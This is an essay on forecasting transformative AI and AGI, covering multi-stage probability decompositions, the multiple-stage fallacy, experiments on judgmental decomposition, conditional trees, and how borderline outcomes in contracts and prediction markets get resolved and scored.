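Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, at scale. They divide the question into ten events that must all happen by 2043 and give each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
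|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
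| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The running cost lowers the forecast the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that this much computing would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour in 2023. The cost has to fall about 100,000-fold. They expect better hardware to cut it by no more than about 100-fold within 15 years, so the rest of the reduction would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain.

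Some of the steps are broken down further. For war, they put the chance of a severe conflict by 2042 at 40%. They worry most about an invasion of Taiwan, because nearly all advanced AI chips came from there. They think such a war would be 75% likely to delay transformative AGI past the deadline. The chance that war causes such a delay is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%, which leaves a 70% chance that it doesn't.

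More than three years later, none of the ten steps is settled, but there is evidence on several. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders justified their 60% estimate for algorithms partly by citing the slow progress of self-driving cars and the unreliability of language models. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a week. Their estimate now looks low, although models still do much worse on open-ended work than on tasks a computer can check.

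The step about learning has had the clearest test. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that people learn most skills by practising in sequence, and that an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human. They thought even 40% might be too high. In mathematics and software, AI has since reached expert level without decades of practice. Astra, when run with OpenAI's own software around it, also needed fewer actions than people typically do on nearly all levels of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games. Neither result shows that AI can quickly learn to cook, or to do a job in which nobody records what good work looks like.

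Astra's best run on those games cost $18,817, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for one hour of brain-sized computing in 2023. So AI can do at least some difficult reasoning with much less computation than the brain comparison suggests. AI progress has also continued without a derailment, but if the 30% risk from war were spread evenly over the whole period, getting this far would raise the chance of avoiding it only from 70% to about 75%. We can infer little about robots from any of this.

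Someone who now gives the first three steps 95%, 85% and 60% and keeps the other seven estimates unchanged gets a total of 5%. Even certainty about the first three would raise the total only to 10%, the product of the other seven. But those seven estimates are conditional on cheap, fast-learning AGI already existing, so anyone who has changed their mind about how that would come about should estimate them again.

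### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through, from the early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each one. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By the following spring Trump had passed four of the stages, so Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two and win the nomination, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

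The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to warn against the whole style of reasoning. He describes three errors that all make the final number too low.

The first mistake is to use probabilities that aren't properly conditional. Silver's estimate for the fifth stage should have assumed that Trump had already got through the first four, which would make him a much stronger candidate than he looked in August 2015. Yudkowsky thinks this is hard even for people who know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes our beliefs less than experiencing one does.

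Another error is to treat a step as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, notes that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had listed as the sixth never took place. A forecaster could make the same mistake by assuming that AI needs robots to transform the economy, if it could do so through office work alone.

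The last error is a reluctance to give high probabilities. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the plan has about a 60% chance. A forecaster who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and says 80% for each step will get 11%. People who have read about the dangers of overconfidence are especially prone to this error, and anyone who wants a low answer can get one by adding more steps.

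Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that people shouldn't reason this way at all. The multiplication rule is a theorem, and the errors are all in what people put into it. One reader replied that the name blurs two claims, that using stages is a fallacy and that making these particular mistakes is a fallacy. Another reader, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

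Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death can one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepts that people can misuse the method but defends careful use of it. A commenter who partly sided with Yudkowsky explained why the conditioning is so difficult. If the early steps all go well, the most likely explanation may be that cryonics has become popular and well funded, which would improve the odds at nearly every later step. Kaufman's list had about thirty probabilities, and adjusting each one for the success of all the earlier steps would be daunting.

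Splitting a question into parts can also make an estimate too high. If any one of several routes would be enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that they all fail. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each have a 9.6% chance together, but someone who finds 1% too extreme and says 5% will get 40%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point, which matters for forecasts of AI takeover because people often list many ways things could go wrong.

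### How much correlation matters

Suppose a milestone has five stages, and a forecaster thinks each has a 50% chance when considered alone. If the stages are independent, the milestone has a 3.1% chance.

Now suppose the forecaster's uncertainty is mostly about a single thing, whether AI progress will be fast or slow. The two are equally likely. Each stage has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, so each still has a 50% chance overall. But the milestone's probability is now

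0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%,

more than nine times as high. The multiplication rule gives the same answer if the forecaster conditions correctly. The first stage has a 50% chance. Its success is strong evidence of fast progress, so the second has an 82% chance given the first, the third has 89%, and the last two have about 90% each. Someone who moved only from 50% to 60% after each success would be making the right kind of adjustment and would still get 6.5%.

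The effect is smaller when the worlds differ less. With chances of 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%, the total is 8.5%. Correlation can also lower a forecast. If building AGI makes war more likely, the chance of avoiding war should go down after the earlier steps succeed, so multiplying the unconditional figures would give too high an answer.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about these problems and discuss Silver's mistake. They say their steps are general enough to cover any algorithm, and that their only strong assumption about how AGI would be reached by 2043 is that it would run on conventional chips made in expensive factories. They also say their figures are conditional. In a world on its way to transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but they also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war and engineered pandemics.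 Readers who think two steps nearly always happen together can keep the less likely one and set the other to 100%.

Their best defence is a second calculation with a deadline of 2100, in which they drop the step about learning speed, raise the probabilities of the others to between 75% and 99%, and get 41%. This shows that a long list of steps doesn't have to produce a low answer, but not that the figures for 2043 are right. Two of those figures look doubtful even on the paper's own terms.

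One difficulty is the order of the steps. The five derailments come after the growth in chip production. But if that growth has already happened, a war that would have prevented it presumably hasn't, so the chance of avoiding derailment should be close to 100%. A footnote concedes that it may make more sense to ask about chip production on the assumption that nothing derails it. Either order is legitimate, because

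P(chips) × P(no war given chips) = P(no war) × P(chips given no war).

The product is correct if the 46% for chips is conditional on no war or other disaster, but if that figure already includes the risk of disasters, the later steps count them twice. Even removing all five derailments would raise the total only to 1.1%, still far below the contest judges' estimates.

The other difficulty, which could matter more, is how much AI will speed up its own development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that it will do so greatly, because early AGI will be expensive and research is limited by money, not by a shortage of clever people. They allow that AGI cheaper than a human "could wildly accelerate R&D", but say that transformative AGI would have arrived by then. In their list of steps, however, AGI has become cheap by the third step, before robots and chip production. Their probabilities for those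 two steps, 60% and 46%, should therefore include the effect of cheap AGI working on robots and chip factories. They do expect it to accelerate both somewhat, so the dispute is over how much. Factories take time to build however clever the designer is, which limits how much higher the probabilities could be.

### Experiments with wheat, coins and presidents

Researchers have tested decomposition mostly on quantities that people can look up afterwards. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to answer questions either directly or in parts. Those who answered in parts gave better answers, especially on subjects people knew little about.

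Nearly two decades later, one of the three qualified this result in *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994). MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that decomposition helps only when the answer is both uncertain and very large, because people have little feel for numbers in the millions. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten problems. For each problem, some estimated the answer directly and others estimated several components that multiply to give it. The table shows the average error ratio, calculated by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was exact, and 2 means it was half or double the true value.

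| Quantity | Direct | In parts |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
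| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six large quantities, and the improvement was enormous for car accidents. The median improvement was about fourfold, measured by dividing one error ratio by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as roughly twenty-fold, but their figure of 20 is the median difference between the two ratios.

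Estimates of three of the four small quantities got worse when people broke them into parts. The harm was statistically significant only for the question about Argentine immigrants, where it was very large. People had to start from the population of the United States, and their median guess at that was already wrong by a factor of about two. The components were no easier to estimate than the answer itself, and their errors tended to be in the same direction, so the errors compounded when the components were multiplied. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

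People who answered in parts were also slightly less overconfident. They expected 33% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 9% did. People who answered directly expected 39%, and 11% did.

An AI milestone is uncertain, but a probability of 15% or 40% isn't extreme in the way that four billion bushels is. The more relevant condition for breaking up the question is that the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole. The cost of computing meets this condition because there are decades of data on chip prices. "We invent the algorithms" probably doesn't, since it is almost as hard to judge as the original question.

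*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* is closer to forecasting, because its subjects estimated probabilities. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions directly and by giving conditional probabilities that the researchers combined. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the exercise. Combining seems to have helped by averaging out random errors and making the answers less extreme.

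Multiplying the probabilities of stages tends to do the opposite. If a forecaster's probability of the milestone is a fifth too low in each of four scenarios, the overall estimate is also a fifth too low, but if the probability of each of four stages is a fifth too low, the overall estimate is 59% too low. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the field, also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. The students' success is therefore better evidence for dividing a question into scenarios than into stages.

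### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried conditional trees, a method designed to break down questions about the distant future. A conditional tree starts with the outcome people care about and adds earlier events that would make it more or less likely. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

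The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent a minute judging each question, and the researchers used their judgements, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and eleven experts answered a random selection.

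The study scores a question by its value of information, which is how much the answer would be expected to change someone's forecast. A question scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would make a large difference. One version of the score measures the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. The standard measure of uncertainty about a probability *p* is

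H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

which is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. Farah's probability of mass unemployment is 30%, so her uncertainty is 0.88. It would become 0.97 if AI automated 90% of remote jobs (her forecast would rise to 60%) and 0.47 if it didn't (her forecast would fall to 10%). She gives the automation a 40% chance, so she expects to be left with 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.67. The question would remove 24% of her uncertainty. The same calculation for George, whose forecast would rise to 20% or fall to 10%, gives only 2.4%. The automation question is ten times as informative for her as it is for him.

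In the study, the superforecasters' best question was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. It would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

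The comparison somewhat favors the new method. The same eight superforecasters helped choose the shortlist and then scored it, while the popular questions were chosen because many people had answered them, and none had been written to be informative about extinction. Single respondents with strong opinions also pushed up some of the averages. The quick first round was a poor guide to the experts' views, since a 2030 question that the team had drawn at random from the bottom half of that round came second in the experts' ranking.

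More importantly, the study measured how much people expect to learn, not whether their forecasts are accurate. The experts put the probability of extinction at 17% on average and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%, but the trees don't show which group is closer to the truth. The first questions resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues propose checking from then on whether people change their forecasts as much as they said they would. For now, conditional trees are a promising way to choose questions and find out why people disagree.

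### Checks on a set of answers

A judge can check a decomposed forecast for consistency long before anyone knows the outcome. If the forecast is inconsistent, at least one of its numbers is wrong, though a consistent forecast can still be inaccurate.

A person's probabilities must never rise as the threshold gets stricter or fall as the deadline gets later. If Farah gave a 40% chance that 90% of remote jobs would be automated and a 45% chance that 99% would be, she would have to change one of her answers. The judge should check each person's answers before averaging them, because an average can hide individual mistakes.

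The scenarios' probabilities must add up to 100%, and the overall probability of an outcome must lie between its lowest and highest probabilities within the scenarios. It must also be at least as large as the contribution from any one scenario. For example, someone who gives an event a 50% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the event happens, must put extinction at 5% or more overall. McCaslin and colleagues built this last rule into their survey, which prompted respondents to revise any answer that broke it.

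**Direct and composed estimates.** The forecaster should give a direct estimate before estimating the parts, so that their product can't influence it. Suppose Farah's direct estimate for AGI is 15%, but her estimates for the four stages are 40%, 50%, 60% and 50%, which multiply to 6%. It is better to look for the cause of the gap than to settle on a figure in between, as people in an earlier experiment by MacGregor and Sarah Lichtenstein tended to do. Raising each stage by about a quarter, to 50%, 63%, 75% and 63%, would give 15%, so a little too much caution at each stage could explain the whole gap. If she reconsiders the stages and still believes her original figures for them, she should lower the direct estimate.

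The judge can also ask for the probability that the milestone won't happen, preferably from different people with similar knowledge. If the two answers don't add up to 100%, the wording has affected at least one of them, or the respondents have left room for borderline cases. When a milestone depends on a sequence of stages, it helps to ask which stage the forecaster expects to fail first. The chance that the third stage fails first, for example, is the chance of passing the first two and then failing the third.

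This replaces Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% forecast with several larger probabilities. Their figures imply a 40% chance that nobody invents the algorithms for AGI by 2043, a 36% chance that the algorithms exist but AI can't learn faster than people, and a 20% chance that it can but costs too much to run. All the other failures together have a chance of just over 3%. Most people would struggle to judge whether 0.4% is reasonable, but after three more years of progress they can judge whether 36% still looks right for AGI that learns no faster than people.

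## Settling borderline cases and scoring forecasts

Consistency checks can find mistakes before a deadline. After the deadline, somebody has to decide whether the milestone happened, and the case may be borderline. By then, people have often staked money or their reputations on the answer, so it is hard to find an impartial judge.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a deal depended on the meaning of "AGI". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research, and Microsoft's rights would lapse once AGI existed. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract, which became public as an exhibit in the Musk v. Altman trial, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's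 board could decide whether a system qualified. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry considered AGI a fantasy.

Under a later agreement, from 2023, AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the December 2024 press report that revealed this threshold. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the old test of outperforming people, and notes that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

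The profit figure was exact, but the condition was the *ability* to generate the profits, so a judge would have had to estimate what a system could earn. The condition also measured earning power rather than intelligence, so a system that could do everyone's job might have failed the test if competitors kept its price low.

OpenAI still decided alone, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI prematurely because of one impressive model (Fortune, 2025). A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) described, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided, so less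 depended on the verdict than before.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the two companies for not saying who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but under the published terms it had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI.

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, they amended the deal so that payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies.

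Less than five months later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and proclaimed the AGI era. If it had formally declared AGI under the October terms, the panel would have had to rule on a borderline system with a large share of OpenAI's revenue at stake. Under the amended terms, the payments don't depend on whether anyone calls Astra AGI.

Other industries have also moved away from vague triggers. Whether investors in catastrophe bonds lose money after a disaster now tends to depend on measurements such as the wind speed at a particular place, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Biotech mergers often make part of the price depend on whether regulators approve a drug by a certain date. Forecasters can only partly copy this approach. OpenAI and Microsoft could use a date to divide revenue, but someone who wants to know when AGI will arrive can't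 replace that question with a date.

### Whether the capture of Maduro was an invasion

In early January 2026, US special forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela, from a compound in Caracas. The raid killed 75 people. Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, had a contract called "Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?" with several deadlines. It would pay out only if US forces began an offensive meant to give them "control over any portion of Venezuela". Quartz reports that traders had wagered more than $10.5 million on an invasion in 2026, most of it on the 31 January deadline.

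Many traders who had bet on a US invasion of Venezuela thought they had won. Soldiers had entered the country by force and taken its head of state, and President Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela. The traders believed the raid met the Merriam-Webster definition of an invasion, "incursion of an army for conquest or plunder", which SAN's *What’s an invasion?* cites. One position was worth nearly half a million dollars, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*.

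Polymarket disagreed, calling the raid a "snatch-and-extract mission" and saying that Trump's remark, made while he was also referring to talks with the Venezuelan government, wasn't enough to make it an invasion. The price of a yes fell below 5%. One trader complained that "words are redefined at will". According to Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, the 31 January contract eventually settled as a no, with $8.4 million traded on that date alone.

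The ruling fits the contract better than the angry traders admitted, because the rule required an intention to control territory and the dictionary definition they relied on also mentions a purpose. But the traders had a point about the evidence, since nobody can observe an intention directly and a president's statement that his country will run another country is some evidence of one.

The rule relied on "a consensus of credible sources" to settle such doubts, according to a press report that Slashdot reproduces. This works for clear cases, but credible sources are likely to disagree about a borderline one. The rule's default, which counted anything short of its definition as a no, decided the matter.

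A forecaster who predicted in December that US forces would enter Caracas, seize Maduro and leave would have understood the situation well but lost money by betting on "invade". Polymarket did settle a separate contract about US forces in Venezuela as "yes". A set of nested thresholds, from any military operation to the occupation of territory, would have given that forecaster credit for the lower ones.

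### A market whose creator left

Polymarket at least had a rule to interpret. On Manifold, the play-money site, a user called RemNi created a long series of markets on whether AGI would arrive before a given year, the latest being 2048. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* describes AGI as able to "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", and lists abilities such as learning quickly and learning from experience. RemNi then deleted the account, so traders had nobody to ask what these words meant.

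A moderator, dreev, suggested copying the rule of a better-known market. Candidates included a long, adversarial Turing test and the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could use much like a remote employee. Dreev had bet heavily against AGI in these markets and disclosed the conflict of interest. The remote-worker definition seemed harder to satisfy, so it would help those bets, and dreev was half inclined to choose the Turing test just to avoid being accused of bias.

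The traders objected to both the Turing test and the remote-worker definition. Some had bet on "no" because they thought RemNi would never accept a Turing test. One expected the Turing test to resolve the market to "yes" a year or two late, because the leading AI companies try to stop their models from deceiving people. Another considered the remote-worker definition too weak, since a system could do useful work without learning quickly from experience.

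One trader asked why anyone should change the criteria, which seemed pretty clear. Dreev answered that it was clear only that AI hadn't met them yet. A vague rule seems clear as long as every system plainly fails it. The market for 2026 stood at about 1%, so choosing between a strict and a loose meaning hardly affected it, but the later markets use the same description, and there the choice could matter a great deal. Suppose traders think AGI before 2030 has a 20% chance on the strict meaning and a 40% chance on the loose one. A moderator who chooses the loose meaning then makes every bet on yes worth twice as much as it would be on the strict one, even though AI hasn't changed.

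### A judge, a panel or a vote

A single named judge can settle cases quickly and with little effort, and forecasters can study the judge's past decisions. But the judge may have a stake in the answer, as OpenAI and dreev did, or may disappear, as RemNi did. The rule should bar the judge from betting and name a successor.

A panel reduces the influence of one person's quirks or interests, but the case remains borderline. If each of three members independently has a 60% chance of saying yes, the majority says yes 65% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, the majority's chance is also 50%. A panel can also publish how its members voted, and readers learn more from a two-to-one split than from a bare "yes".

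Voting widens the group further, but voters may have money on the result. Polymarket sends disputed cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. imToken, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, argues that large holders can steer the outcome. It would be safer to give each person one vote and exclude anyone with a bet, though on a small site, excluding bettors might leave no one who understands the question.

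All three remedies require forecasters to predict people as well as AI, as the question about Nick Bostrom did. If *q* is the chance that the judge, panel or voters say yes to a borderline case, then Clara, who gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance of a clear yes, 45% of a borderline system and 30% of a clear no, should forecast

25% + *q* × 45%.

The forecaster no longer needs a theory of what a half-true claim means, because *q* is an ordinary probability about the judge's decision. But if the judge uses an unusual standard, her forecast will mislead readers about AI even though it accurately predicts the decision.

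### Partial payouts

A contract can instead pay part of the stake in a borderline case. If it pays $1 for a clear yes and 50 cents for a borderline system, a ticket is worth 25 + 22.5 = 47.5 cents to Clara. A scoring rule can similarly count a borderline outcome as one half.

Paying half for borderline cases lowers the stakes of each decision. When a $1 contract pays all or nothing, a slight disagreement about the threshold can change the payout by the full dollar. A half payout creates two boundaries to argue about, one on each side of the borderline region, but only 50 cents depends on each. A panel could go further and set the payout by the share of its members who vote yes.

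The drawback is that a price of 50 cents could mean either that traders are certain the system will be borderline or that they think clear AGI and clear failure are equally likely.

### The bias from cancelled questions

Cancelling borderline cases changes the best forecast even for cases that have a clear answer, although it looks like the fairest remedy because nobody wins or loses over an unclear case.

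Suppose the rule annuls Clara's question if 2030 ends with a borderline system. Her forecast then counts only in the other 55% of futures, and 25 of those 55 points are clear AGI. Her best answer is

25 / (25 + 30) = 45%.

We can check this with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where yes is 1, no is 0 and a lower score is better. If Clara says *p*, her expected score is

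0.25 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.30 × *p*²,

because a cancelled question adds nothing. This is lowest at *p* = 0.25 / 0.55, or about 45%.

Clara was supposed to forecast AGI by 2030, but her 45% is the probability of AGI by then *given that the case turns out to be clear*. A reader who takes it as the chance of clear AGI will overestimate that chance by 20 points. Someone who gave 5% to a clear yes, 89% to a borderline system and 6% to a clear no would also answer 45%, even though they expect a borderline system.

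Cancelling has the same effect on the forecast as dividing the borderline futures between yes and no in the same ratio as the clear ones. Clara's 45 borderline points split into about 20 for yes and 25 for no, so her forecast is again 25 + 20, or 45%. Nobody would choose that split deliberately, because how close a borderline system comes to AGI doesn't depend on how likely the clear cases were.

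The table shows how the rule for borderline cases changes Clara's best answer while her view of AI stays the same.

| What happens in a borderline case | Clara's best forecast |
|---|---|
| It counts as a no | 25% |
| It counts as a yes | 70% |
| A judge decides, with a one-in-three chance of a yes | 40% |
| The contract pays half | 47.5% |
| The question is void | 45% |

Cancellation also distorts track records. Out of a hundred independent questions just like Clara's, about 25 would end in a clear yes, 30 in a clear no and 45 in cancellation. A forecaster who correctly gave a clear yes a 25% chance each time would find that about 45% of the 55 or so scored questions came true, and would look far too cautious.

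Questions can also become void when their resolution rule no longer applies. In a survey of 421 forecasters, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high during 2025. Epoch AI reports that the question went unresolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April. If companies are more or less likely to drop a category when its rating is about to rise, scores on the remaining questions give a skewed picture of the forecasters' skill.

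One trader in the RemNi market argued that sites should avoid cancelling long-running markets, because people who have already taken profits could lose them years later. A question writer who still wants a cancellation rule should reserve it for failures such as a missing data source and give borderline cases a separate outcome.

### Forecasts that cannot fail

Without a rule, people tend to settle borderline cases in their own favour. Suppose that, on Clara's evidence, one pundit announces that AGI will arrive by 2030 and another that it won't. The first can claim success in the 70% of futures that don't end in a clear no, and the second in the 75% that don't end in a clear yes. In the 45% that end with a borderline system, both will say they were right, so neither will have to learn from the outcome.

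A forecast that no outcome could contradict can't be scored. A clear outcome could still contradict most vague forecasts, but in borderline cases their scores depend on the judge. Suppose Clara says 40% and a rival says 70%, and the result is borderline. If the judge says yes, the rival scores better, with a Brier score of 0.09 to Clara's 0.36. If the judge says no, Clara scores better, with 0.16 to the rival's 0.49.

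Public scorecards have to interpret vague forecasts before grading them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its twelve forecasts by August 2026, with one hit and four misses. The hit, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, is easy to check. The misses included forecasts that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025. The first gives an exact percentage but leaves open whose code it covers, and the second could mean anything from one paying customer to millions of jobs. The verdicts may well be right, but they depend on the meaning the grader chose. The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, so its one-in-five hit rate doesn't show how well AI forecasters do in general.

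Clara can avoid most of this by forecasting two questions: whether there will clearly be AGI, and whether there will be at least a borderline case. She gives the first a 25% chance and the second 70%. If the result is borderline, the answers are no and yes, and her two Brier scores add up to 0.25² + 0.30² = 0.15. A forecaster who gave only 10% to a borderline case and 45% each to a clear yes and a clear no would get 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.41. Clara does better because she gave a borderline case a 45% chance, a forecast that would have gone unscored if the question had been cancelled. A judge still has to decide where the borderline region begins and ends, but each decision affects only one of the two scores.

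### Errors on sharply defined questions

People misjudged AI progress even on questions with exact answers, which suggests that vagueness isn't the main cause of bad AI forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts on such questions in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

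| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

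Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's. Their errors were mistakes about AI, since no reasonable choice of definition turns a score of 32% into 94%. Todd traces them to two causes. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of the forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that on a curve of this kind, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. These mistakes could be identified because the forecasts were more specific than a prediction of "impressive progress in mathematics". Todd had corrected both by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

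Cotra had a similar experience. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and the forecast felt much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's results in November confirmed that it was too low.

Even exact quantities leave a little room for misunderstanding, and Epoch AI tried to estimate how much this affected one set of forecasts. The median forecast from 421 people for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Some might have confused annualised revenue, which projects the current rate over a full year, with the total for the year, but only two of the 33 who explained their reasoning clearly did. The survey had also given forecasters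 an outdated starting figure. With the correct figure, and growth at the top of the range many of them expected, they would have forecast about $19 billion. That is still more than $11 billion too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

Other forecasts were accurate or overestimated the change. The same forecasters' median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated progress on one software benchmark and expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. They were an unusual group, and half of them expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters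 were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. At 80% reliability, the task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those Google measured. This doesn't contradict Todd's figures, because a model can beat every forecast of its benchmark scores and still disappoint its users. Naam and Todd disagree about which measures matter most. The claim that "AI progress was faster than expected" is vague even though the claims behind it are exact, because its truth depends on how much weight someone gives to mathematics, revenue and ordinary office work.

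## Worked example: transformative AI

Suppose a government asks for the probability of transformative AI by 2040. Forecasters define the term in several ways, some based on what AI can do and others on what it has done to the world.

### What counts as transformative

The best-known definition of transformative AI is AI that causes a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2016, Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could be capable of doing, without human help, all the work scientists do to develop a technology that causes such a transition. It could be capable of the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at about the cost of human workers. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main cause of the transition. AI could qualify without being AGI, for example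 by greatly speeding up one important science. Neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, AI that could do most jobs would meet the detailed definition, but it might never be used to do them and so might not cause a transition.

"On the scale of the industrial revolution" is hard to put into numbers. According to a question on Metaculus, the world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850. Today it grows by about 3%. If a comparable change means another tenfold rise in the growth rate, growth has to reach 30% a year, and the economy would double in under three years. If it means the same rise in percentage points, growth has to reach only 3.9%, as it has in several years this century.

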